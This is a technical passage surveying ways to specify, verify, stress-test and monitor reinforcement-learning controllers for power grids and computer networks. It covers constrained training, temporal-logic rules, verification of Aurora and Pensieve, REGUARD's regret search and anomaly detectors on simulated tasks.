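J₀ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy π, J₁ is the expected discounted sum of costs, and d is the limit on J₁. Suppose the cost at each step is the loading of a line. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a steady loading of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so d = 100 amounts to an average loading of 1.

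Many training algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J₀(π) − λ(J₁(π) − d)

The algorithm improves the policy for the current value of λ, then adjusts λ. If the limit is 100 and the total cost is 110, λ rises. If the cost is below 100, λ falls, though never below zero. The multiplier λ acts like a weight in a reward, but the algorithm finds its value, so the engineer only has to supply a limit in familiar units.

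A limit on average loading is weak protection for a power line. If the loading is 0.7 for 55 minutes and 1.4 for the remaining five, the average over the hour is about 0.76. The policy satisfies an average limit of 1, even though the line is 40% over its limit for those five minutes. It would violate a constraint that requires loadingₜ ≤ 1 at every step t.

Counting overloads helps only partly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.1 overloads a day permits one overload every ten days, but it also permits ten overloads on one day in every hundred, which could be far more dangerous.

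Limits on totals are right for anything that works like a budget. In an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car has to reach a charging station before it uses up its battery. It doesn't matter which kilometre uses the most energy.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) write in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that constraints that apply at every step are among the most common in practice and the hardest to satisfy. One difficulty is that a single multiplier λ can't represent a separate limit in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to supply the multipliers. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish methods that keep the controller safe during training from those that make it safe only after training. A constraint in the training objective doesn't block actions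 once the controller is running, so operators may also need a shield that separately checks each action.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that using constraints still leaves someone with the difficult task of choosing them. This is less of a problem for a power line, because engineers already know its thermal limit. It is more serious for harms nobody has thought to list, such as the car stopping on the ramp, which did not break any speed limit.

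### Signal temporal logic

Power lines heat up gradually, so they can often tolerate a short overload but not a long one. A limit on the average load is too loose to prevent long overloads, but a limit at every step would also forbid short ones. An operator can use signal temporal logic to specify exactly which overloads are allowed. It combines simple comparisons, such as "loading ≤ 1", using "and", "or", "not" and symbols for time. □[a,b] means "at every moment between a and b", and ◇[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b".

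Grid frequency provides a good example. Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani (2025), in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements*, report that Great Britain's grid operator must keep frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and aims for 49.8 to 50.2. A rule for the minute after a power station fails could be:

□[0,60] (49.5 ≤ f ≤ 50.5) ∧ ◇[0,30] □[0,30] (49.8 ≤ f ≤ 50.2)

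The symbol ∧ means "and". The frequency must stay inside the wider band for the whole minute. It must also enter the narrower band within 30 seconds and then stay there for another 30 seconds. The time limits are only examples.

A robustness score measures the margin by which a recorded signal meets the rule. The first step is to find each reading's distance to the nearest limit, counted as negative if the reading is outside the band.

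| Seconds after the failure | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (Hz) | 49.90 | 49.60 | 49.70 | 49.85 | 49.90 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Margin in the wider band | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin in the narrower band | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"At every moment" takes the smallest margin, so the first half of the rule scores 0.10. "At some moment" takes the largest result among the possible starting times. A 30-second period starting at 0, 10 or 20 seconds includes a negative margin, but one starting at 30 seconds has a smallest margin of 0.05, so the second half scores 0.05. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the whole rule scores 0.05, which means the grid met it with 0.05 hertz to spare. If the reading at 30 seconds had been 49.75, the score would have been −0.05 and the grid would have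 broken the rule.

Engineers can use this score as a reward because it shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) presents a method for training controllers on such formulas. The score has drawbacks as a reward, since it depends on a whole stretch of time instead of a single step and reflects only the worst moment in that stretch. Scoring a rule that covers both frequency and line loading also requires comparing hertz with a ratio, so someone must choose a common scale, which amounts to choosing weights again.

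A controller that measures every five minutes could miss a violation that begins and ends between two readings. *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023) makes the rule stricter at the sampled moments, so that a controller that meets the stricter version must also meet the original.

Writing a rule in logic can expose gaps in its wording. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) translates into logic a rule that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is developing for data centres. When grid voltage drops briefly, data centres tend to disconnect to protect their equipment. In Virginia in 2024, a fault on one transmission line led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. The Texas rule requires them to stay connected, keep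 drawing a minimum amount of power, and return to 90% of their earlier power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A momentary spike to 90% would satisfy the literal wording of the last requirement, so the team added a minimum time that the power has to stay at that level.

They then simulated a 200-megawatt data centre and compared two controllers. One minimised a weighted sum of voltage error and control effort, with none of the ERCOT requirements in its objective. It met the rule when the weight on effort was 0.001. At 0.8 it disconnected about a third of a second into the fault, and at 5 it disconnected as soon as the fault began. The other controller had the logical rule as a constraint and complied at all three depths of voltage drop tested.

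Neither controller was learned, and the guarantee covers only the modelled equipment and the assumed pattern of voltage and demand. The comparison still shows how much can depend on a weight that nobody can check by reading it. The logical method can also show that no controller could meet the rule, as it did for the data centre's original power converters. Training on a reward would have produced a poor controller without showing whether the training or the equipment was at fault.

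### Rules from older algorithms

Logic works well when a rule already exists. Video streaming has no equivalent of a grid code, and it is often hard to say that a particular bitrate was wrong. But for years engineers have used hand-written algorithms to choose bitrates. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecTRA, a program that uses these algorithms as references and turns their behaviour into rules.

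Each rule has a precondition, which gives a range for each of several inputs, and a postcondition, which lists the outputs allowed when all those inputs are in range. One rule for Pensieve applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video, the last two chunks each took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds to download, and the one before took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds. The controller must then choose one of the two lowest bitrates, 300 or 750 kilobits per second, which makes sense because the video is close to stalling.

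SpecTRA derives such rules from records of the reference algorithms at work:

1. It divides the range of every input into equal parts, which splits the space of possible inputs into small boxes.
2. It keeps the boxes in which it has enough observations of every reference algorithm.
3. It collects all the outputs the algorithms chose in each box, and discards the box if they chose every possible output between them, since that rules nothing out.
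4. It groups nearby boxes with similar outputs, using a clustering method that looks for dense groups and ignores isolated points.
5. It draws the smallest box that contains each group. This becomes the precondition, and the outputs seen in the group become the postcondition.

The program took less than 30 seconds to produce 30 rules for Pensieve from two older streaming algorithms. In a test on new recordings, the rules covered 26% of the situations that a standard-sized Pensieve network encountered, and the network followed them in 97% of those. Chaudhary and colleagues also used a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that a network always follows a rule or to find an input for which it doesn't. It found violations of 22 rules, proved that the network always follows 2, and ran out of time on 6. It found violations of 20 rules for a smaller version of the network and 28 for a larger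 one.

These results are compatible because the verifier looks for rare failures that ordinary recordings may never contain. In a separate search for extreme outputs, the larger network chose the highest bitrate when only one chunk was left in the buffer and the previous download had been slow, where a simple reference algorithm would have chosen the lowest. However, some of the violations the verifier found may be unrealistic, because it could set the inputs that a rule leaves out to any value within their observed ranges.

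For Aurora, SpecTRA produced a single rule from two older congestion-control algorithms. The original Aurora network satisfied it every time in the recordings, but the verifier ran out of time after ten minutes without reaching a result. The rule is also very weak, because it requires only that the sending rate change. Chaudhary and colleagues mention an earlier finding that Aurora sometimes kept lowering its rate to the minimum on an excellent network. A controller that did this would satisfy the rule at every step until it reached the minimum.

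A rule based on existing algorithms can inherit their mistakes. Engineers adopt a learned controller because they hope it will do better than those algorithms, which it can only do by sometimes acting differently, so the rule may treat an improvement as a fault. SpecTRA reduces this risk by allowing any output that at least one reference algorithm chose, but it can't correct a mistake that they all share. Adding more reference algorithms would leave fewer situations in which the rule excludes any output.

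The rules also simplify the algorithms they come from. One of the two streaming algorithms broke them in 13% of the situations the rules covered, and both congestion-control algorithms broke the Aurora rule about a fifth of the time, so Chaudhary and colleagues present the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements. An engineer could use a violation as a reason to examine a decision more closely, but would need other evidence to call the decision wrong.

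## How can serious failures be found before the controller is switched on?

A good average score can hide a severe failure if the conditions that cause it are rare. Suppose a congestion controller loses 94% of the achievable throughput in 1% of its tests and performs perfectly in the rest. Its average falls by less than 1%, but an operator whose busiest link has those conditions will lose nearly all of that link's achievable throughput.

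Average reward can also hide differences in when controllers fail. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original. They then worked out when each copy would fail to slow down despite heavy packet loss. Some copies failed only when loss fluctuated, with the highest recent reading at least twice the lowest. Others failed only when readings could exceed a fixed level.

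Engineers have several ways to look for such failures in advance.

| Method | What it examines | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Every input in a stated range | That a rule always holds, or a case that breaks it | Works only for small networks and simple models of the surroundings |
| Adversarial input changes | Small changes to the controller's inputs | That a particular input produces a bad action | The input may be physically impossible |
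| Random testing | Conditions drawn at random | That the controller fails in a particular case | Easily misses rare failures |
| Regret-based search | Conditions in which the controller does much worse than a reference algorithm | That the controller fails where another method succeeds | Cannot show that no worse failure exists |

### What verification has shown about Aurora

A verifier takes a neural network, a condition on its inputs and a description of a bad output. It either finds an input that meets the condition and produces the bad output, or proves that no such input exists. Ordinary testing can find such inputs but can't prove that there are none.

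A controller makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects what it observes next. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that checks a series of *k* decisions by linking *k* copies of the network. Aurora's input covers its ten most recent intervals, so each copy receives the previous copy's history shifted by one interval. The worst-case effort grows from about 2ⁿ for one decision by a network of *n* neurons to about 2ᵏⁿ for *k* decisions.

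Eliyahu and colleagues checked four rules. In the table, "excellent" means that delay stays within 1% of its minimum and no packets are lost. "Heavy loss" means that at least half the packets are lost while delay stays low, which can happen on a link with little room for packets to queue.

| Conditions | Rule | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Don't stay at the same rate forever | No violation found within 10 decisions |
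| Excellent | Eventually raise the rate | Violated: Aurora can keep lowering its rate to the minimum and stay there |
| Heavy loss | Lower the rate immediately | Violated: Aurora can hold its rate steady while heavy loss fluctuates |
| Heavy loss | Eventually lower the rate | No violation found within 8 decisions; longer checks ran out of time after 24 hours |

These results apply to a modified Aurora. The verifier couldn't handle the original network's smooth activation functions, so the team replaced them with simpler ones and retrained the network. Its reward was similar to the original's. Eliyahu and colleagues say that more training, or hand-written rules that override the network, might remove the violations.

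A search limited to eight decisions can't rule out a problem that takes longer to appear. Amir and colleagues therefore looked for a run of bad decisions from any starting point. If no run of five can exist, neither can an endless run, because it would contain a run of five. They reported proving, in about four and a half hours of computation, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss.

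A later study contradicted that result. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) tested the same four rules with their own tool and found that Aurora can break this one too. They traced the discrepancy to an error in the whiRL team's translation of the rule into a formula, and report that the team confirmed the mistake. A second conflict remains unresolved. Amir and colleagues also reported a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate on an excellent network, but both other teams found violations of what appears to be the same rule. A verifier proves only the formula it receives, so an engineer should have someone else check the translation before relying on a proof.

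Yang and colleagues also looked for the point at which Aurora starts to meet the rules for heavy loss. They allowed up to 100 packets sent for each one delivered, and found that Aurora was certain to slow down only if every recent reading was above about 50. This fits the pattern Amir and colleagues saw in some of their copies, since 100 is about twice 50. It also suggests that fluctuating loss causes more trouble for this network than steady loss.

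Verification can also expose a badly balanced reward. Using whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues found that Pensieve could request the lowest quality for all but the first chunk of a 36-second video, even though every chunk downloaded quickly. They found no case in which Pensieve kept requesting higher quality on a very poor connection. They suspect that the large penalty for stalls made the controller too cautious.

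### Training against certified properties

*Canopy* (2024) calculates a certificate that measures how far a congestion controller is from satisfying a property, and uses this distance to adjust the reward during training. A yes-or-no answer from a verifier would give the training algorithm little guidance.

Yang and colleagues use a similar method. Suppose, as in their example, that the output must stay above 0 in certain conditions. Early in training, a verifier can prove only that it stays above −5. Later, it can prove that the output stays above −2. The controller still breaks the rule, but the tighter bound gives the training algorithm a measure of its improvement. On a simulated pendulum, their method produced an average reward of −144.8 over 20 training runs, compared with −146.5 for ordinary training and −153.7 when every violation carried the same penalty. The runs varied by 7 to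 10 points, so enforcing the rule doesn't seem to have reduced performance much. However, each run took 809 seconds instead of 150.

Certified training only helps with properties that someone has written down. *Canopy* uses five, all for a single flow of traffic, so its certificates don't cover how several senders would share a link. Rewarding progress toward a property doesn't guarantee that the finished controller satisfies it, so engineers still need to verify the final network.

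### Adversarial inputs and random tests

A quicker way to find bad behaviour is to calculate which small changes to a neural network's inputs would alter its output most. This works well for image classifiers because the pixels in an image can vary almost independently, but a controller's inputs depend on one another. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki point out that this method, applied to the network controller Sage, could combine readings for a fully used link with readings for massive packet loss on an uncongested one, which no real link could produce together.

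Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem with Aurora. They found that lowering one input slightly could change its output by more than they allowed, but the lowered value would mean that more packets had arrived than the sender had sent. Such a test may still help show how a controller would respond to a faulty sensor.

Random testing avoids impossible inputs if the tester varies the network conditions and lets a simulator calculate what the controller observes. But if bandwidth can take ten values in each of 50 intervals, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to test. Many are easy for any controller, and others are so bad that no controller could do well. Searching for the sequences that give the lowest reward doesn't solve this, because it tends to find network outages.

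### How REGUARD searches for avoidable failures

Hè and colleagues built a program called REGUARD that searches for high regret instead of low reward. For a sequence of network conditions *e*, the regret of a controller π is:

R(e) = J(π*; e) − J(π; e)

J is the expected total reward, and π* is the best available policy for those conditions. Suppose a controller scores 3 during an outage and the best policy scores 5, so the controller's regret is 2. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, the controller scores 20 and the best policy scores 85, so its regret is 65. The fast link exposes the more serious fault, even though the controller scores higher there.

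REGUARD runs one search inside another. In the outer search, a separate reinforcement learning agent chooses the network conditions step by step and earns a reward for increasing the controller's regret. To keep the conditions realistic, the operator limits what the agent can choose, for example by capping the loss rate or how fast bandwidth can change.

The inner search has to find the best policy for each sequence, which is usually impossible to calculate, so REGUARD runs several reference algorithms and uses whichever does best. For Sage, these are the hand-written congestion controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each one runs in its own emulated network, and REGUARD applies the same changes to every network at the same moment. For Park, which assigns jobs to servers, the reference algorithms are three simple rules, such as choosing the server that would finish the job soonest.

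For Pensieve, REGUARD finds the reference by trying every possible series of bitrates for the next few chunks and picking the best one for the bandwidth that actually follows. Three chunks with six bitrates each give 216 combinations. No real player knows the coming bandwidth, so part of Pensieve's measured regret may be unavoidable.

### What REGUARD's bound covers

Hè and colleagues prove a bound on how close the search comes to the worst case:

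R(found) ≥ R(worst) − ε − δ

Here ε is how far the outer search falls short of the highest regret it could have measured with its portfolio, and δ is how far the portfolio falls short of the best policy in the worst-case conditions. If the worst possible regret is 70, ε is 5 and δ is 10, REGUARD must have found a case with a regret of at least 55.

The portfolio can't beat the best policy, so the measured regret is never higher than the true regret. Under the worst-case conditions, the measured regret is lower than the true regret by at most δ. The outer search finds conditions whose measured regret is within ε of the maximum measured regret, so their true regret is within ε + δ of the maximum true regret.

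The proof assumes that the operator's limits leave at least one possible sequence, that a worst case exists, that all rewards are finite, and that ε and δ bound the two errors. The last assumption is the hardest to check, because Hè and colleagues don't claim that their search algorithm always achieves a given ε, and an operator can't measure δ directly. If REGUARD finds a large regret, the operator knows that the worst case is at least that bad in the test environment. A small regret could mean either that the controller is sound or that the search was poor.

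The bound also doesn't cover conditions outside the operator's limits or harms missing from the reward. For Sage, REGUARD scores delivery rate, delay and packet loss but leaves fairness between senders to future work, so it would not detect a version of Sage that took bandwidth from other senders. Like SpecTRA's rules, it also misses any weakness that all the reference algorithms share.

### What REGUARD found

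Hè and colleagues report performance losses of 43–64% across the three controllers in the scenarios REGUARD found. Sage's average loss was 63.8%, compared with 1.7% in normal conditions, and Park's was 43.5%, compared with 0.3%. In one scenario with high bandwidth and intermittent packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's.

Random testing did better than its reputation. It found an average loss of 40.7% for Sage. For Pensieve, it exposed larger gaps than three purpose-built search methods did, although the gaps REGUARD found were about seven times larger than those from random testing. REGUARD also had a large advantage for Park, where no other method found an average loss above about 7%.

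In the recordings, when bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to get the window back to half its earlier size. BBR also cut its window but regained half of it in 50 milliseconds. Slowing down was reasonable, but Sage recovered too slowly. In one series of jobs, Park sent 97% of the small ones to slow servers even though fast servers were idle.

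### Turning failures into correction rules

REGUARD then uses these recordings to write rules that correct the controller while it runs:

1. It selects the scenarios in which the controller's regret exceeded a threshold.
2. At each step, it compares the controller's action with the action of the best reference algorithm, and labels the step "back off", "push harder" or "abstain".
3. It describes each observation by comparing it with normal operation, for example "delay is in the lowest quarter of its usual range".
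4. A rule-learning program finds combinations of these descriptions that predict the labels.

One rule for Sage applies when packet loss has surged into the top 5% of its normal range, delay is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. The rule then raises Sage's output by a fixed amount. Pensieve's rules exclude certain bitrates, and the player uses the remaining one that Pensieve rated highest. If no rule applies, the controller's action goes through unchanged.

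An engineer can read these rules and object to them, which is impossible with a list of network weights. However, the labels are only approximate because REGUARD selects steps using the regret of a whole scenario, and some of those steps may have done no harm.

The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the performance gap in the scenarios REGUARD had found. Hè and colleagues tested the rules on different recordings from those used to write them. They then searched for failures of the corrected controllers and rewrote the rules using all the examples found so far. After three rounds, the largest average loss that REGUARD could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. They measured this improvement with the same search program, so other kinds of failure may remain. The first rules also worked less well on failures found by a rival search method, Indago, removing 22% of the gap for Pensieve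 and 36% for Park.

Retraining worked less well than the correction rules. Hè and colleagues continued training the controllers on the difficult scenarios, but this recovered only part of Sage's lost throughput and damaged its performance in normal conditions. Across the retraining methods, the gap in normal conditions grew by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and about fifteenfold for Sage, while the correction rules reduced that gap by 19–36%. This is probably because a neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so teaching Sage to send faster on a lossy link also changes how it behaves in other conditions, whereas a rule changes the action only when its conditions hold.

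The rules are fast enough to use. Sage has 10 milliseconds to make each decision, and it uses about 41% of that time without the rules and 48–50% with them. All the results come from simulators and emulated networks.

### Learned voltage control in New England

Power grid researchers have mostly tested controllers by simulating particular faults. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, ran such tests with ISO New England, the region's grid operator. Despite the title, they ran the controllers only in simulation, on a 14-bus test grid, a synthetic 200-bus grid modelled on Illinois, and ISO New England's own model. They merged that model's roughly 21,000 buses into about 1,200.

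The controllers' main task was to bring every voltage back to within 5% of its normal value. The grid operator's staff had three main concerns.

One risk was that the grid model used for training might be wrong. To test this, the team trained controllers for the two smaller grids on models with errors in the lines' impedance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes current. In the hardest version, every line had a random error of up to 20%. When tested on the correct model, the controllers still fixed voltages almost as well as possible, usually in one step, but they sometimes wasted more energy in the lines.

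Staff also worried about line outages. Shi and colleagues trained a controller on the New England model with 20 outages, some involving two lines at once, and tested it on ten others. It corrected the voltages in one step in all 5,000 test scenarios, which is good evidence that it had not just memorised its training cases. But the model has about 3,400 branches, so almost 5.8 million pairs of outages are possible. The team chose the ten test outages for their variety and difficulty and did not search systematically for the worst ones.

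The third concern was unnecessary action. On the 200-bus grid, a controller rewarded only for correct voltages moved all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 tests. Shi and colleagues added a reward for leaving equipment alone, and the number of adjustments fell.

A method that chose from 625 fixed combinations of generator settings learned more slowly and adapted less well to outages than one that could choose any value. But the more flexible method needed more computing power and was more sensitive to its training settings. Most of the training time was spent exchanging data with the program that calculates power flows.

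### How grid agents cope with outages

Correcting a voltage in one step is much easier than running a whole grid for a month. In the RL2Grid benchmark, Marchesini and colleagues measured what fraction of a simulated month each agent could keep the grid running. They tested three common reinforcement learning algorithms that changed the grid's topology. The agents chose from 50 actions, preselected because they tended to keep the grid running. The table gives the best result for each grid.

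| Test grid | Disruptions | Learned agent alone | With a hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 buses | Maintenance and surprise outages | 6% | 29% |
| 118 buses | Planned maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 buses, with batteries | Maintenance and surprise outages | 7% | 28% |

Both hand-written rules leave the agent in charge only when a line reaches 95% of its capacity. Below that level, one rule does nothing and the other gradually restores the grid's original layout. On the 36-bus grid, even the best combination lasted only about nine days on average.

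Surprise outages only partly explain the failures, since agents also failed early on the 118-bus grid with only planned maintenance. Grid size seems to matter a great deal, and success on the 14-bus grid is a poor guide to performance on larger ones. These results come from standard algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, so specialised systems might do better.

On the 14-bus grid, agents trained with constraints added to their objective through a Lagrangian penalty controlled the grid poorly and overloaded its lines more severely than agents trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made it harder for the agents to learn the task at all.

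### The gap between simulator and real system

Every result in this section depends on how well a simulator, an emulator or a mathematical model matches the real system. Marchesini and colleagues list several ways in which Grid2Op differs from real power grids. It uses synthetic data, and its largest grids in RL2Grid have 118 buses, while real grids may have thousands. It also lets an agent connect any piece of equipment to either busbar in a substation, although real substations often lack the necessary switches. An agent could therefore learn to depend on an action that operators can't carry out on the real grid.

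Some of the simulator's simplifications affect what the agent learns about danger. RL2Grid disconnects a line after more than two time steps of overload, or about ten minutes, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. The simulator also cuts lines at random, but operators must ensure that the grid can survive the failure of any single component. A controller may pass thousands of random tests that never include a failure it can't handle.

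Network researchers can get closer to real conditions. REGUARD ran Sage with the actual Linux networking software and emulated only the links, which captures details a simple simulator leaves out. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that even training on the live network would not remove the problem, because routes change and new senders arrive. The usual statistical guarantees for machine learning apply only when operating conditions resemble those in training.

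Engineers can partly account for a simulator's errors by deliberately introducing errors into it, as Shi and colleagues did with impedance. This shows whether a controller can tolerate the errors they thought to include. They could also feed a controller live measurements and record its proposed actions without carrying them out, which would reveal strange decisions under real conditions. But the operator or controller actually running the system would determine the state before each decision, so the record could not show a failure like Sage's slow recovery, in which the controller's own earlier decisions kept its sending rate low.

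## How can operators tell that a running controller has met unfamiliar conditions?

No simulator includes everything that can happen to a real grid or network, so operators also need to monitor a controller while it runs. They can use an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual each time step is compared with records of normal operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detector can flag a fault without identifying it, but only if the fault changes a signal that the detector monitors.

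| What to monitor | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Readings unlike those in the records | A normal reading that arrives late |
| Actions | Separately trained copies of the controller choose differently | Mistakes that all the copies share |
| Value estimates | Separately trained value functions forecast different rewards | Forecasts that agree but are wrong |
| Response to actions | The next reading differs from a model's prediction | Errors that are small at each step but add up |

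### Four ways to calculate a score

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings is from its usual average. It takes account of how much each reading normally varies and which readings tend to move together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here *x* is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the readings vary together. Suppose electricity demand and line loading have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4.2. If demand is two above and loading is two below, d² is 80. Neither reading is very unusual alone, but the combination almost never occurs.

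A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a lasting change that is too small to notice in any single reading:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

The monitored quantity is *e*, its usual average is ν, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose ν is 0, *k* is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when the running total *g* reaches 5. If *e* rises to 1 and stays there, *g* grows by 0.5 per step and the alarm sounds after ten steps. A single reading of 3 adds 2.5 to *g*, which falls back to 0 over the next five steps if *e* returns to 0.

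Ensemble disagreement uses several models that predict the next state from the current state and action. Each model trains on a different sample of the same records:

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

*M* is the number of models, ŝₘ is model *m*'s prediction, and s̄ is the average prediction. The predictions tend to be close together in situations that the records cover well and further apart elsewhere. If three models predict line loadings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is 400 times as high as if they predict 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. The score doesn't use the reading that follows, so it can miss a change in how the equipment responds.

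Prediction error does use that reading. A detector called PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, draws several possible next states from each model in an ensemble and scores the smallest error:

z = min ‖s_next − ŝ‖²

The score is high only when the actual outcome is far from every prediction. It can therefore reveal a fault even when each reading looks normal, for example if a valve opens but the flow doesn't change.

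### Tests on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing. The controller reads eight values, such as position, speed and tilt, and picks one of four engine actions. The team fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of anomaly, introducing the anomaly a third of the way through each flight.

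The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly and how many steps passed, on average, before it raised an alarm. AUROC is the probability that a step during the anomaly scores higher than a normal step, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Flights ended 334 steps after the anomaly began, and a flight with no alarm counts as 334 steps in the average.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
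|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine repeats an old action | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually scaled up | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
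| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements scaled up for one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

"Window statistics" are summaries of recent readings, such as their average and spread. The density estimate scores how rare a reading is in the records.

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, while most changes in how the craft moved took much longer. Late readings were hard to detect because each was a real measurement from up to ten steps earlier, so it looked normal. PEDM would have had to flag 85% of normal steps to catch 95% of the steps with late readings.

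PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal flights, so many anomalous steps scored higher than usual without reaching it. When all movements were scaled up, window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM, 0.899, but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with PEDM's 297. An operator who chose between the two by AUROC alone would have received the alarm 270 steps later.

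The simplest methods did badly overall. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649 and CUSUM 0.495, although Mahalanobis distance scored 0.981 on the sudden shift.

These scores depend on how large the team made each anomaly. PEDM reached 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.608 when they were 1.15 times normal. The results also come from one controller on one task.

How researchers choose the normal steps for comparison also matters. A detector's output often rises during a flight even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late steps with early ones can make a useless detector look good. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge scored 0.90 when tested this way, but 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared the same time steps in disturbed and undisturbed flights.

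### A wider comparison

In November, the same team extended the work in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, including walking robots and an arcade game, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. Their own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, 0.827 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.740 for CUSUM. ACTI's lead was largest for the mildest anomalies, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

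ACTI has one model that predicts the next state and another that works backwards from the next state to the current one. The team expected the comparison between the two to reveal anomalies, but a version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. Most of the improvement came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps. For medium-strength anomalies, this raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Comparing each score with the normal score for that point in the run also helped. A power grid runs continuously, so a similar adjustment there might use a separate baseline for each hour of the day.

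The averages cover only noise, missing readings, sudden shifts and stuck actuators, the four anomalies that the team could test on all six tasks. All four had been fairly easy to detect on the lander. Late readings remained hard to detect, and ACTI scored about 0.68 on the two tasks where the team could test them.

### Errors that persist from one step to the next

Many detectors are good at noticing random errors but miss persistent ones. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which distorts every image in a similar way. To imitate such faults, they generated errors that depend on earlier ones:

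Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ε is the new random part of the error, and φ controls how much of the previous error carries over. At φ = 0.95, nearly all of it does. The readings were noisy from the start, and the detector had to identify when the errors changed from independent to correlated.

PEDM did little better than chance when this noise affected the observations, with an average AUROC of 0.59. It scores each step separately, and a single correlated error can look like an independent one. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics over the last ten steps, including how strongly readings resemble earlier ones. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations. The team also added CUSUM to both detectors. In one test,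 where the task was to balance a pole on a cart and the noise was medium, DEXTER then raised the alarm after 13 steps on average and PEDM after 133.

PEDM was much faster than DEXTER when a fault was sudden and severe. When Nasvytis and colleagues added strong noise to the cart's actions, PEDM detected the problem in under two steps, while DEXTER took 69. They suggest using both kinds of detector together.

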